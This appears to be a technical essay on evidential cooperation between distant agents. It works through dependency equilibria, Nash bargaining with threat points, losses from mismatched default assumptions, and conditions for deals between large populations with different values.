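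Treutlein's general Theorem 38 explains why so many outcomes pass the test. A compromise is a dependency equilibrium if there is some other set of strategies, the fallback, such that every player, whatever her type, does at least as well under the compromise as she could by any action if the others played the fallback.

The proof constructs suitable beliefs. Suppose everyone believes that all players follow the compromise with probability 1 − 1/r and that all play the fallback with probability 1/r. Conditional on one player taking an action outside the compromise, the others must be playing the fallback. The best she can get is then her best result against the fallback, which by assumption is no better than the compromise. As r grows, everyone approaches certainty that all will follow the compromise, and the comparison stays the same. An action in neither the compromise nor the fallback has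 probability zero under these beliefs, so Treutlein adds a much smaller chance, on the order of 1/r², that one player takes such an action while the others play the fallback.

He proves a corresponding theorem for resources that agents can divide as finely as they like, so the construction also covers Alice and Bob. Suppose they think there is a 99 per cent chance that both follow the Nash bargaining solution and a 1 per cent chance that both keep everything. If Alice keeps everything, Bob must be doing so too, and she gets 10 instead of the 11.31 she would get under the bargaining solution.

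The result resembles the folk theorems for repeated games, in which a wide range of outcomes can be equilibria because players can retaliate against anyone who departs from them. Here Bob never learns what Alice did, so he cannot retaliate, and her keeping everything is only evidence that he has kept everything too. The belief that players depart from the compromise together deters departures, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game.

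The fallback thus serves as a default, and the proof puts few limits on it. It need not be an equilibrium, so the players may have no reason to carry it out. Treutlein uses this freedom to show that even a compromise calculated from threats is a dependency equilibrium. If the fallback is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, such as the own-values default, an outcome only has to give every type at least as much as the fallback to be a dependency equilibrium. This is Treutlein's Corollary 52, and Spohn had already proved a two-player version.

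When the default actions aren't an equilibrium, a compromise can be better than the default for both agents and still be irrational for one of them. Suppose that by default Alice spends one unit on Bob and he serves himself, so that she gets 9 and he gets 4.58. If they instead each spend 2.7 units on Bob, she gets 9.6 and he gets 4.65. But Alice can get 10 by keeping everything, even if Bob does nothing for her, so no belief about Bob could make this compromise rational for her. Her generous default doesn't change this, because she can drop it.

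Even with this limit, many outcomes remain possible. If Alice and Bob both take the own-values default as the fallback, every point on the Pareto frontier that leaves neither of them worse off is a dependency equilibrium. So is the first swap between them, although it is not Pareto optimal, and so is the selfish outcome itself. Spohn regards the Pareto-optimal equilibria as the most attractive, but this doesn't narrow down the choice among those points on the frontier. Other fallbacks support other ranges of outcomes, and many different fallbacks can support the same outcome. Alice and Bob could therefore know that they are both rational in this sense and still not know which compromise to carry out.

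This abundance is typical of dependency equilibria. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) explains that a game's Nash equilibria are isolated points unless its payoffs are related in a special way, while its dependency equilibria lie in a set that usually has many dimensions. By the paper's formula, this set is a curve for two players with two actions each, and it has four dimensions for three such players and 1,013 for ten.

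### What the agents have to share

Treutlein assumes a finite number of agents who all maximise conditional expected utility. Disagreement about defaults is compatible with both assumptions, but it makes others harder to defend.

One assumption is a common prior, meaning that all agents start with the same probabilities for everyone's types and differ afterwards only because each knows her own type. Bob and Carol can disagree about her default without violating this assumption, because whether her custom would survive a refusal may be part of her type, which she knows and he has to guess. They would violate it if they still disagreed after accounting for what each knows, for instance because Carol's society considers customs fragile and Bob's considers them robust on the same evidence. Treutlein is unsure how far evidential cooperation breaks down without a common prior.

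He also assumes that the structure of the game is common knowledge: everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In his bargaining model, that structure includes the disagreement point, so two agents who calculate from different disagreement points are not playing the same game, whether they disagree about what would happen or about what ought to count. His model without bargaining has no disagreement point, so a purely normative disagreement can affect it only by changing what the agents do or expect each other to do.

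Disagreement most directly breaks the assumption that everyone shares one belief about everyone's actions, including the fallback. Such a shared belief is sufficient for cooperation but not necessary. Suppose Bob thinks Alice would spend a tenth of a unit on him if he refused, while Alice thinks she would spend nothing. No single belief can contain both expectations, so they are not in a dependency equilibrium. But both may find it best to carry out the Nash bargaining solution, since Bob would get only about 3.61 by refusing.

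Treutlein himself calls the shared belief too restrictive unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation makes the agents' beliefs converge. Spohn and colleagues derive a dependency equilibrium by assuming that the players know the game, each other's rationality and each other's beliefs, and know that the others know these things. This limited mutual knowledge is much less than full common knowledge, but still more than distant agents have.

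*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) does not assume that agents share a belief. In its subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's way of acting is best according to its own beliefs about itself and its links with others. The paper proves that certain learning agents come close to such an equilibrium by interacting, provided that the possibilities they consider from the start include the true one. This equilibrium describes disagreeing agents better, but Alice and Bob get no observations to learn from, so each could aim at a different compromise, wrongly expect the other to follow, and never find out.

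Finally, Treutlein treats cooperation as a one-off decision, assuming that the agents can commit themselves and that nothing they learn later about their situation changes the compromise. Disagreement about defaults is consistent with these assumptions, but it causes more trouble if they fail. If Carol can withdraw later, Bob has to predict what she would do after withdrawing, and she may no longer follow the custom she had when she joined.

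### Beliefs that depend on the choice

The analysis so far takes the agents' conditional beliefs as given and works out which actions those beliefs support. Treutlein doubts that evidential cooperators can always separate forming these beliefs from choosing an action. To learn what Bob would do if she kept everything, Alice has to work out what someone who reasons as she does would conclude in his situation. But Bob faces the same question about her, so she can't finish forming the beliefs that are supposed to guide her choice without partly settling that choice. For instance, committing to respond to Bob's choice in a certain way may change what he should do, and therefore what she should expect of him. In a comment on a draft of Treutlein's paper, Max Daniel linked this problem to his doubts that evidential cooperation has practical implications for humans.

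Thinking about a correlation can also weaken it. Suppose Bob resembles Alice in every respect except that he has never considered evidential cooperation. Their choices may have been correlated before she considered it, but a decision she reaches by thinking about it is little evidence of what he will choose. She needs a correlation that holds even after she has taken it into account.

One response is that an equilibrium requires only that the agents' beliefs and choices fit together, not that they form the beliefs first. Meulemans and colleagues show that at least some idealised agents can achieve this, predicting each other consistently despite the regress of each predicting the other's predictions. Spohn and colleagues describe ways of revising beliefs step by step that can lead players to a dependency equilibrium, if the process settles down at all. These results count against the charge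 that mutual prediction is incoherent, but where several equilibria exist, Alice still can't tell from consistency alone which one Bob's reasoning will reach. Treutlein answers that people need some beliefs about distant agents anyway, and can try to improve their guesses both by reasoning about what such agents believe and by imagining how they would bargain.

The circularity doesn't affect Bob's own-values default or his old habits, since neither depends on what he predicts about Alice. It is harder to predict what he would do if he considered cooperation and refused, because that may depend on what he thinks she would do in the same position. A threat is harder still to predict, because Bob would choose it for its effect on a compromise that depends on both their defaults.

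## How the default moves the cooperation point

If Alice and Bob both use the Nash bargaining solution, their default payoffs determine how much weight each of them gets. The solution maximises the product of their gains over those payoffs, so at that point any small trade between them raises one gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other. A unit of utility therefore counts for more when it goes to the agent who has gained less. The solution also maximises a weighted sum of utilities in which each agent's weight is one divided by its gain. Alice gains 1.31 and Bob gains 0.68, so Bob's utility has 1.92 times the weight of Alice's. If Bob's default payoff were lower, he would gain more from any given compromise, his weight would fall, and the compromise would move in Alice's favour.

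### One game under two defaults

Treutlein gives an example of how far a default can move the compromise. The players are Erin and Frank, and each cell lists Erin's payoff, then Frank's.

| | Frank helps Erin | Frank serves himself | Frank harms Erin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erin helps Frank | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Erin serves herself | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Treutlein assigns the actions to the players the other way round in his text, but his results fit only the assignment used here. Without the last column, the game is an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and the own-values default gives each player 3. With that default as the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution is for both to help, which gives each player 4.

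Suppose that Frank's default is to harm Erin, while hers is still to serve herself. The disagreement point is then −3 for Erin and 2 for Frank. If both helped, Erin would gain 7 and Frank 2, and the product of their gains would be 14. The product is largest, at about 15.1, when Erin always helps and Frank helps with a probability of one quarter, serving himself otherwise. Erin then gets 2.5 and Frank 4.75, so their gains are 5.5 and 2.75. Treutlein gives the solution as (5.5, 2.75), but these are gains from the disagreement point, not payoffs. The difference matters because Erin's payoff of 2.5 is less than the 3 she gets if both serve themselves.

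Frank gives up 1 unit by default to make Erin 6 units worse off, and this raises his final payoff by 0.75. The first half of the harm doesn't contribute to that gain. If his default had left Erin with 0 instead of −3, and he had still given up 1 unit, the compromise would still have been 4 each, because the Pareto frontier has a corner there. Moving away from the corner in Frank's favour means Erin loses 2 units for each unit he gains, so the Nash solution stays at the corner until her weight falls to half of his.

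One of Frank's payoffs in the game breaks additive separability, under which distant agents' contributions should add up. Erin's help is worth 2 units to Frank in the first two columns but nothing in the third. Changing his payoff in the top right cell from 2 to 4 fixes this without moving either compromise, so the effect of the threat does not depend on the flaw.

### Why Nash let threats count

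The disagreement point (−3, 2) is the threat point of this game, because neither player could get a better compromise by changing their default. If Frank served himself by default, he would end up with 4. If he helped Erin by default, the disagreement point would be (5, 2), which is already on the Pareto frontier, so he would get only 2. If Erin helped Frank by default, she would start from −4 instead of −3, and the compromise would give her 2.

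Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations where threats can play a role. His earlier paper with the same title (1950) derives a solution both from general properties it should have and from a model of the negotiation. Kohlberg and Neyman point out in *Cooperative Strategic Games* (2017) that this negotiation mixes competition with cooperation, since the players choose threats against each other before they share the gains fairly.

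If the players can also transfer payoffs to each other one for one, Nash's solution has a simple formula. Let s be the largest total payoff available, and let d be the largest lead that the first player can secure over the second. The first player gets (s + d)/2 and the second gets (s − d)/2. Kohlberg and Neyman illustrate this with a game in which the first player chooses between two rows. The first row gives either (2, 1) or (−1, −2), depending on the other player's choice, and the second gives (−2, −1) or (1, 2). The largest total is 3, and the first player can always finish 1 ahead by choosing the first row, so she gets 2 and the other player gets 1. This holds even though the game looks symmetrical and an equal split of 1.5 each seems natural, since each player can guarantee an average payoff of 0.

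With transfers, a threat is worth making whenever it harms the other player more than it harms the player who makes it. Erin would then get 1.5 and Frank 6.5, because the total available is 8 and Frank can ensure a lead of 5 by harming her. Without transfers, he can benefit from her weak position only by helping her less, which takes twice as much from her as it gives him. Distant agents cannot make transfers, so threats affect their compromise less than the formula suggests.

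A threat is also worth less if carrying it out would harm the person making it. Kohlberg and Neyman extend the solution to more players and consider an official whose approval many people need before they can produce anything. If she can refuse without penalty, her position is worth about a quarter of the total output. If she expects a penalty equal to half of the output her refusal destroys, it is worth about 6 per cent.

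Nash derives the threat point from the usual conditions for the Nash bargaining solution and two further ones. The first is that losing default options should never benefit a player. The second is that, for each player, there must be a way to restrict both players to a single default action each without making that player better off. Treutlein notes that Nash's proof keeps a player's default options separate from the actions available in a compromise. Treutlein's own model doesn't, so the proof does not carry over directly, although he thinks an extension is plausible.

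### Threats that nobody can issue

Frank can't tell Erin about his threat, so it can affect her only if she infers that he would harm her if she pursued only her own interests. Such beliefs can at least be consistent, because even a compromise calculated from threats is a dependency equilibrium.

Treutlein proves this by contradiction in Proposition 61. Suppose Erin could get more than the compromise gives her by taking some action while Frank carried out his threat. If she had made that action her default, she would have ended up with more than the compromise gives her, because the Nash solution never gives a player less than their default payoff. But then the original defaults would not have been the threat point, since she could have improved on hers. The threat point can therefore always serve as the fallback that supports the compromise. In this game, Erin can get at most −3 if Frank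 harms her, and he can get at most 3 if she serves herself, both less than they get from the compromise.

Frank can benefit from his threat even if Erin thinks it is very likely a bluff. The compromise leaves her worse off than mutual selfishness would, but she may still prefer to help. Suppose she is certain that he will do his part if she helps. If she serves herself instead, she thinks he will harm her with probability t and otherwise serve himself, so her expected payoff is 3 − 6t. Helping gives her 2.5, which is better whenever t is above one twelfth.

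It is harder to see why she should assign even that probability. Frank loses a unit by harming her, and by the time he would have to carry out the threat, doing so can no longer affect what she does. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated games with contracts than in Nash's original setting. Distant agents have no contracts or repeated dealings with each other, so they face the problem in its original form. An evidential reasoner in Frank's position would carry out the threat only if he had bound himself to do so or took doing so as evidence of something good elsewhere.

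The best reason for counting threats is that distant agents may choose a compromise by imagining a negotiation. If their experience of bargaining resembles ours, they know that strikes and obstructive officials affect what people get. They would have to deliberately leave this effect out, and Nash's solution includes it automatically.

But an agent who reasons evidentially also has to consider what her own policy on threats indicates about others' policies. Suppose she is in Erin's position towards one partner and in Frank's position towards another. If everyone counts threats, she gets 2.5 from one relationship and 4.75 from the other, for a total of 7.25. If nobody does, she gets 8. She should therefore ignore threats when her own policy is strong evidence of her partners' policies. This argument doesn't apply to an agent who can harm others' values but whose own values nobody can harm.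 Such an agent is always in Frank's position, and if there are many of them, agents in Erin's position can't assume that their partners will ignore threats.

### Agents who start from different defaults

Suppose Erin calculates from the own-values default and Frank from the threat default. She aims at 4 each, and he aims at 2.5 for her and 4.75 for himself. Erin has only one way of helping and uses it in both compromises, so she can't accept the better one and reject the worse one. The outcome is therefore the one Frank aims at, and Erin doesn't know that it differs from the one she calculated. If their defaults were swapped, both would get 4. The disagreement wastes nothing in this game, and the outcome depends only on the default of the player who could make the threat.

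Treutlein's Theorem 6 concerns additively separable games in which each agent maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utilities. The outcome is Pareto optimal if they all maximise the same sum, with a positive weight on everyone. It is not Pareto optimal if each agent's own frontier is smooth and any two agents use different relative weights.

Weights act as exchange rates. An agent who maximises a weighted sum of utilities keeps trading one side's utility for the other's until the rate at which she can trade matches her weights. Suppose Alice has stopped where giving up a little of her own utility would produce twice as much for Bob, and Bob has stopped where he could trade his utility for hers one for one. If Alice gives up 1 small unit, Bob gains 2. If Bob then gives up 1.5, Alice gains 1.5. Both are half a unit better off, so their original choices can't have been Pareto optimal.

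At a corner of the frontier, an agent makes the same choice under a range of weights. Treutlein notes that agents with slightly different weights can still reach a Pareto optimal outcome there, which protects Erin and Frank.

Agents who apply the Nash solution to different defaults will usually arrive at different weights, so using the same bargaining rule is not enough to avoid waste. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) examines a related difficulty, in which independently trained agents pursue different welfare functions, or measures of how good an outcome is overall. One might maximise the sum of the payoffs and another the smallest payoff. In the paper's analysis, this disagreement matters only in asymmetric bargaining problems, because all the welfare functions select the same outcomes in symmetric ones. But a disagreement about defaults can cause problems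 even in a symmetric game between agents who both use Nash's rule.

### Measuring the loss

Two hypothetical agents, Grace and Henry, are in identical circumstances. Each can produce any combination of x units for Grace's values and y units for Henry's, provided that x² + y² is at most 1. If each serves only their own values, both get 1. With that as the shared default, the Nash solution is for each agent to produce about 0.707 units for Grace's values and 0.707 for Henry's, so that both get about 1.414. They would reach the same compromise if they started from literal inaction, where both get 0, because that default also gives them equal payoffs. They would therefore still reach it if Grace used one of these defaults and Henry used the other.

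Suppose Grace assumes that without a deal she would serve her own values and Henry would do nothing. Her disagreement point is then (1, 0), and she looks for the compromise that maximises (x − 1)y among totals with x² + y² = 4. Each agent would produce c units for her, where 4c² − c − 2 = 0, so c is about 0.843, and 0.538 units for Henry. Grace therefore expects a total of 1.686 for herself and 1.076 for him. Henry makes the mirror-image assumption, so his disagreement point is (0, 1), and he produces 0.843 for himself and 0.538 for her. Each actually gets 1.381. That is 0.381 more than if both had served only their own values, or about 92 per cent of the 0.414 they would each have gained with a shared default.

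They would lose just as much by being too modest. If Grace assumed that she would do nothing and Henry would serve himself, she would produce 0.538 for herself and 0.843 for him. If Henry likewise assumed that he would do nothing and Grace would serve herself, both would again get 1.381. The loss comes from the difference between their weights, whether selfishness or generosity causes that difference.

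However, one kind of mistake is more tempting than the other. If only Grace starts from the default that favours her, she does better than under the shared default.

| | Henry starts from (1, 1) | Henry starts from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Grace starts from (1, 1) | 1.41, 1.41 | 1.24, 1.55 |
| Grace starts from (1, 0) | 1.55, 1.24 | 1.38, 1.38 |

The choice between defaults is another prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Henry does, Grace gets more by starting from the default that favours her, but both get less if both do so. Evidential reasoning can in principle help here too, since her choice of default may be evidence about his, but the evidence has to be stronger than cooperation itself requires. Producing 0.707 for each of them is better for Grace than serving only herself only if her evidential influence on Henry exceeds 0.41. The shared default is better for her than the one that favours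 her only if her influence on his choice of default exceeds 0.80. Two agents could therefore be similar enough for cooperation to be worthwhile and still each have reason to claim a favourable default.

The smaller the bias in Grace's favour, the stronger the evidence her choice must provide about Henry's. Near the fair compromise, if she takes slightly more for herself, her gain almost exactly equals Henry's loss. Taking more would therefore still be attractive to her unless their choices were almost perfectly correlated. As in Hofstadter's game, the required correlation is weaker when her choice is evidence about the choices of many other agents.

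### When the loss is small and when it is large

Grace and Henry lose little because their frontiers are curved. Near the fair compromise, each can trade their own utility for the other's at close to one for one, so a small error in the weights mostly moves utility between them and wastes hardly any. If each errs by an angle δ in choosing a point on the circle, both get √2 cos δ. Here δ is about 12.5 degrees, so each gets about 97.6% of the √2 they would get without the error.

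Suppose Alice starts from the own-values default, but Bob thinks she would have spent a quarter of a unit on him anyway. She aims at the compromise in which each spends 1.85 units on Bob, and he aims at the one in which each spends 2.24. Alice gets 10.91 and Bob 4.04, compared with 11.31 and 3.84 if both had used her default. Almost all of Alice's 0.4 loss goes to increasing Bob's utility, since a better allocation could have given Bob the same 4.04 and Alice only about 0.01 more. In this example, that waste, measured in Alice's units, is a quarter of the squared difference between the weights they put on Bob's utility. Doubling the difference therefore quadruples the waste.

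Agents with mismatched defaults lose more of the gain from cooperation when the frontier is flat than when it is circular. Suppose two agents can each produce 1 unit for their own values, 1.2 for the other's, or any mixture in between. With a shared own-values default, each devotes all its resources to the other's values and both get 1.2. With the same mismatched defaults as Grace and Henry, each devotes only 60 per cent to the other's values and both get 1.12. They keep 60 per cent of the gain, compared with 92 per cent on the circle. If each agent can produce k units for the other instead of 1.2, the share they keep is k/2 for any k between 1 and 2. Once k reaches 2, they lose nothing. The share lost is therefore largest when k is close to 1 and there is little to gain.

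Widely different weights can cause large losses even when the frontiers are curved. An agent arrives at such weights if it thinks the other would do very badly without a deal, as a threat default implies. The other then seems to gain a lot from almost any compromise, so the agent sees little reason to give it more. If both agents think this way, each ends up serving almost only itself. Some pairs of defaults leave no compromise that both agents would accept, but agents can lose most of the benefit of cooperation with much less extreme defaults.

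How quickly this happens depends on how fast returns diminish. Treutlein considers agents whose utility grows with the logarithm of the resources spent on their values. He relates this to Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", where getting the gains from trade at all matters far more than one's share of them. The next table compares such agents with Grace and Henry when both agents in a pair put the same extra weight on their own values. In the logarithmic columns, each agent divides its resources between the two sets of values. In each place, a set's utility is the natural logarithm of the units spent on it there, or zero for one unit or less.

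| Weight on own values for each unit on the other's | Share of gain kept on the circle | Logarithmic, 100 units each | Logarithmic, a billion units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.57 | 92% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 3 | 64% | 91% | 99% |
| 9 | 25% | 68% | 95% |

An agent with a weight of 9 spends only a tenth of its resources on the other's values. On a logarithmic scale, a tenth of a billion units is nearly as good as half a billion, so both agents still get almost all of the gain from cooperation. On the circle, they lose three quarters of the gain with the same weights. In the logarithmic case, Grace and Henry's mismatched defaults would lead to weights of just under 2, and the two would keep about 97 per cent of the gain with 100 units each and more than 99 per cent with a billion.

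It is unclear which of these cases best describes actual distant agents. Someone who values happy lives equally wherever they occur may have nearly constant returns to resources, while someone who wants each region to contain a few great works of art may have steeply diminishing ones. Treutlein leaves open how much agents would lose by using different models or bargaining rules, and how the loss would be spread across value systems. Even if the total loss were small, agents whose partners all start from unfavourable defaults could lose much of their own share.

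A later result limits such losses, but only for agents who can inspect each other. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. If the programs would otherwise settle on a wasteful outcome, they can renegotiate to one that is better for both players. The paper shows that under mild conditions on the players' beliefs, each player prefers a program that renegotiates. Renegotiating guarantees them a minimum payoff even if they have not agreed on a particular improvement in advance. Grace and Henry could use such a procedure to move from 1.381 towards 1.414 if each could read how the other had reached a decision. Otherwise, neither can tell that they started from different defaults, and each has to choose weights that do reasonably well across the defaults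 the other might be using.

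## When different defaults leave no deal that both accept

Grace and Henry lose only part of their potential gains to mismatched defaults. Other agents can lose the whole deal, because one agent's default leads her to ask for more than the other will give. In an example from Finnveden, the most one side will pay is only 50 cents more than the least the other needs, so a very small disagreement is enough to rule out a deal.

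### The room for a deal

This time, Alice can pay $1 to give Bob $5, and Bob can send Alice any sum. Each chooses before seeing what the other does. Each believes that following a deal, instead of doing nothing, makes it 50 percentage points more likely that the other will follow it too.

If Alice follows the deal, she certainly loses her dollar, but her choice raises her chance of receiving Bob's payment by only one half. If the deal has Bob send x dollars, she expects to gain 0.5x − 1, so she needs x to be more than $2. Bob likewise loses all of what he sends, and his choice raises his chance of receiving the $5 by only one half. He expects to gain 2.5 − x, so he will send anything below $2.50.

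Any sum between $2 and $2.50 therefore leaves both better off by their own estimates. Finnveden suggests that the most natural choice is the sum that gives them equal expected gains. Setting 0.5x − 1 equal to 2.5 − x gives $2.33, and each then expects to gain about 17 cents. Under the Nash bargaining solution, applied to the same expected gains, Bob would send $2.25.

The range is narrow even though cooperation produces a lot of value. If both follow the deal at $2.33, Alice ends up $1.33 richer and Bob $2.67 richer. When they decide, they expect to gain much less, because each counts the full cost of following but only half the benefit of the other's help.

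### A dollar that Bob may send anyway

Now suppose that Bob may have a standing payment of $1 to Alice that he cannot cancel. The sum x in the deal includes this dollar. If both know about the payment, only what Bob sends beyond it counts as a gain for Alice or a loss for Bob. Alice then expects 0.5(x − 1) − 1 and needs more than $3, while Bob will send up to $3.50. If they disagree about whether the payment exists, only the limit of the one who believes in it rises by $1.

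| Who believes Bob sends $1 anyway | Alice needs more than | Bob will send less than | Deals that both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $2 | $2.50 | $2 to $2.50 |
| Both | $3 | $3.50 | $3 to $3.50 |
| Only Alice | $3 | $2.50 | None |
| Only Bob | $2 | $3.50 | $2 to $3.50 |

A default that both accept makes little difference here. The range moves up by a dollar, the equal-gain payment rises to $3.33, and each still expects to gain 17 cents. The default would matter more if Bob had only $3 to send. He could add at most $2 to his standing payment, which is not enough to make Alice better off, so no deal would exist even though they agreed about everything.

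If only Alice believes in the payment, she needs more than $3 and Bob will send less than $2.50, so no deal is possible. A smaller disagreement can also prevent a deal. If Alice thinks the default payment is d dollars and Bob thinks it is e dollars, she needs more than 2 + d and he will send less than 2.5 + e. A deal exists only if d is less than e + 0.5.

If only Bob believes in the payment, the range of acceptable deals is three times as wide as when they agree, but the extra room comes from one of them being mistaken. Suppose they settled on $2.75. If Bob is right about the payment, the deal gives Alice only $1.75 more than she would have received anyway, and she should expect to lose about 12 cents by following it. If Alice is right, Bob gives up the full $2.75 for an expected $2.50, so he should expect to lose 25 cents.

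These limits also depend on each agent knowing what the other will accept. Distant agents might instead assume that they share a default. If only Alice believes in the standing payment, she would then pay her dollar believing that Bob's part of the deal is to send $3.33, while Bob would aim to send $2.33. If there is no standing payment, each has an expected gain of 17 cents, though Alice's false belief would have led her to refuse if she had known how Bob was calculating. If there is a standing payment, she should expect to lose 33 cents by following the deal, and she will never find out.

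### Partners who are already generous

Most agents that give by default could stop giving. Suppose Bob sends the dollar out of habit and gets nothing from it by his own values. When he considers the deal, he can compare it with sending nothing, so the most he will send is still just under $2.50. But Alice may expect him to keep up his habit if he doesn't follow the deal, perhaps because he would most likely fail to follow it only if he hadn't given it much thought. She then needs more than $3 from him, so no deal is acceptable to both, even if they agree completely about Bob's past behaviour.

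If Alice thought that Bob would drop the habit if he refused, she would again accept anything over $2. So Bob's generosity makes him a worse partner to the extent that she expects it to continue after a refusal. A miser with the same options and influence could make a deal with her. Alice loses little, since she can expect her dollar from Bob anyway, but Bob misses the chance of $5 because of a habit he would be willing to give up.

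If Bob cares about sending the dollar for its own sake, he gains nothing he values by withholding it. If both know this, the range is $3 to $3.50, as with the standing payment. Bob then has to send more in total than a miser would, but he sacrifices the same amount relative to his default.

Generosity on Alice's side has a similar effect. If Bob thinks there is a probability h that she would pay her dollar even if she did not follow the deal, his following it raises his probability of getting the $5 by only 0.5(1 − h). The most he will send therefore falls to 2.5(1 − h) dollars. Alice can keep her dollar by refusing, so she still needs more than $2, and no deal is possible once h reaches one fifth.

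### The condition for two agents

Finnveden asks when a deal exists for any two agents, provided that at least one of them can scale their help up or down in proportion to what they give up to provide it. Let a be Alice's estimate of her influence on Bob, and b be Bob's estimate of his influence on Alice. a and b may differ because the agents may have different information.

Say that Alice gives up one unit of value and Bob gains r units from it. In return, Bob gives up x units, and Alice gains s units for each of them. Alice benefits if

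a · s · x > 1, so x must be greater than 1/(as).

Bob benefits if

b · r > x.

Some value of x satisfies both conditions whenever 1/(as) is less than br, which is the same as

a · b · r · s > 1.

So the product of the two influences and the two benefit-to-cost ratios must exceed 1. In the dollar example, the product is 0.5 × 0.5 × 5 × 1 = 1.25. Like the Nash bargaining solution, this test needs no common scale of utility, because changing Bob's units changes r and s by opposite factors.

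High influence on one side can make up for low influence on the other. If Alice thought her influence on Bob was 0.9 and Bob thought his influence on her was 0.25, the product would be 1.125. She would accept anything over $1.11, and he would send up to $1.25.

When both sides have a view about what Bob contributes by default, the limits become 1/(as) + d and br + e, where d is Alice's estimate of that contribution and e is the amount Bob thinks he could not save by refusing. Both are in units of Bob's cost. A deal exists if

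d − e < br − 1/(as).

The right-hand side is the width of the range when nobody contributes anything by default, so Alice's estimate can exceed Bob's by this amount before there is no deal that both accept. In the dollar example, the amount depends heavily on how much influence the agents think they have.

| Influence of each on the other | Alice needs more than | Bob will send less than | Disagreement that ends the deal |
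|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | $2.22 | $2.25 | $0.03 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| 0.75 | $1.33 | $3.75 | $2.42 |
| 1 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

Near-copies could disagree about Bob's default by almost $4 and still find a deal. For agents with an influence of 0.45, a disagreement of even a nickel rules out a deal, and below about 0.447 they have no deal even if they agree about his default. This looks discouraging for evidential cooperation, because distant agents with different values are unlikely to have an influence anywhere near one half on each other.

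### Paperclips and staples

The result changes when many agents share each set of values. Finnveden shows this with a paperclip maximiser who can turn $6 into one paperclip or six staples. The distant staple maximiser needs $6 to make either a staple or a paperclip, so r is 6 and s is 1. Each thinks that following a deal makes the other 10 percentage points more likely to follow it. The product is 0.1 × 0.1 × 6 × 1 = 0.06, far below 1.

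The paperclip maximiser loses a whole paperclip by following the deal, so with an influence of 0.1 she would need more than ten paperclips in return. The deal fails because the staple maximiser expects to gain only 0.6 staples from the six she would make, so he would make at most 0.6 of a paperclip.

Now suppose the universe contains a huge number of agents like each of them, whom Finnveden calls clippers and staplers. Members of the same group also influence each other, but imperfectly. A clipper who follows the deal makes every other clipper 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, and the same is true of staplers. An agent who follows the deal still makes each member of the other group 10 percentage points more likely to do so.

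As in Treutlein's model of large populations, a clipper's own output hardly matters. If she follows the deal, staplers probably make more paperclips and other clippers probably make fewer, so she has to weigh that gain against that loss.

Let there be m clippers and n staplers. Let A be a clipper's influence on each other clipper, and B a stapler's influence on each other stapler, with a and b now standing for influence across the groups. If each clipper gives up one paperclip and each stapler gives up x staples, following is good for paperclips when

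n · a · s · x > m · A,

and good for staples when

m · b · r > n · B · x.

Multiplying the two conditions removes x and both population sizes, and what remains is the earlier product divided by each group's influence on its own members:

(a · b · r · s) / (A · B) > 1.

For clippers and staplers, this is 0.06 / (0.2 × 0.2) = 1.5, so a deal exists. With equal numbers of clippers and staplers, each stapler has to make between two and three paperclips for every six staples a clipper makes. Exchanging six staples for one paperclip would not be enough for the clippers, even though the ratios come from that exchange.

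If everyone has only $6 to spend, the staplers can't make that many paperclips, but the clippers can do less in return. Suppose each clipper spends $2.40 on staples and the rest on paperclips, and each stapler spends all $6 on paperclips. Each pair of a clipper and a stapler who both follow this plan makes 1.6 paperclips and 2.4 staples, compared with one of each if both had served their own values.

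Having more agents on one side changes the terms of the deal but not whether one exists. If there are ten staplers for every clipper, each stapler needs to make only 0.2 to 0.3 of a paperclip. But Finnveden points out that this assumes everyone knows how many agents are on each side. An agent might reasonably treat her own existence as evidence that agents like her are common, and the two groups would then disagree about the ratio. If clippers think there are 1.25 clippers per stapler, they need each stapler to make more than 2.5 paperclips. If staplers think there are 1.25 staplers per clipper, they will make at most 2.4, so no deal is possible even if both groups agree about the defaults.

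### Why only relative influence matters

If every influence in the paperclip example were a thousand times smaller, the expected gain and the expected loss from following the deal would shrink by the same factor, because in a large population both come almost entirely from what other agents do. Their ratio would still be 1.5. With only two agents, the loss is the agent's own sacrifice, which stays the same however little she influences the other.

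The populations have to be large enough to make an agent's own sacrifice negligible, but that doesn't always take many agents. Finnveden notes that the condition also holds in small worlds if A is a clipper's average influence on all clippers, including herself, with her influence on herself set at 1. In the paperclip example, 18 agents on each side are then enough. If all the influences were a hundred times smaller, it would take about 2,200.

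*Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* gives a model with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can keep $1 for its own values or produce $3 to be spread evenly over all million agents. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it has your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't. If you keep the dollar, you should expect about $21 more to go to your values, nearly all of it from agents with those values. If you produce the $3, you should expect about $30 more to go to your values, nearly all of it from agents with other values.

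If every influence in this model were a twentieth as large, keeping the dollar would yield more than sharing it, $2.00 compared with $1.55, because the dollar you keep would be half of that $2.00. With a thousand times as many agents in the same proportions, sharing would again yield more, about $1,515 compared with $1,001. So weak influence doesn't rule out cooperating if the universe is large enough.

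It is a much more serious problem if you have much less influence on agents with different values than on agents who share yours. In the paperclip example, influence across groups is half as strong as influence within them. If it were less than about 41 per cent as strong, the condition would fail, because the benefit-to-cost ratios multiply to only 6 and that product is multiplied by the relative influence twice.

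Finnveden expects agents to generally have more influence on those who are more like them. A possible exception he mentions is someone who thinks AI systems use evidential decision theory more often than members of her own group do. She might have more influence on the average AI system than on the average member of her group. But the AI systems would have correspondingly less influence on her group, so he thinks the product of the two ratios should still be below 1. He says he hasn't worked out what the agents' beliefs must satisfy to guarantee this.

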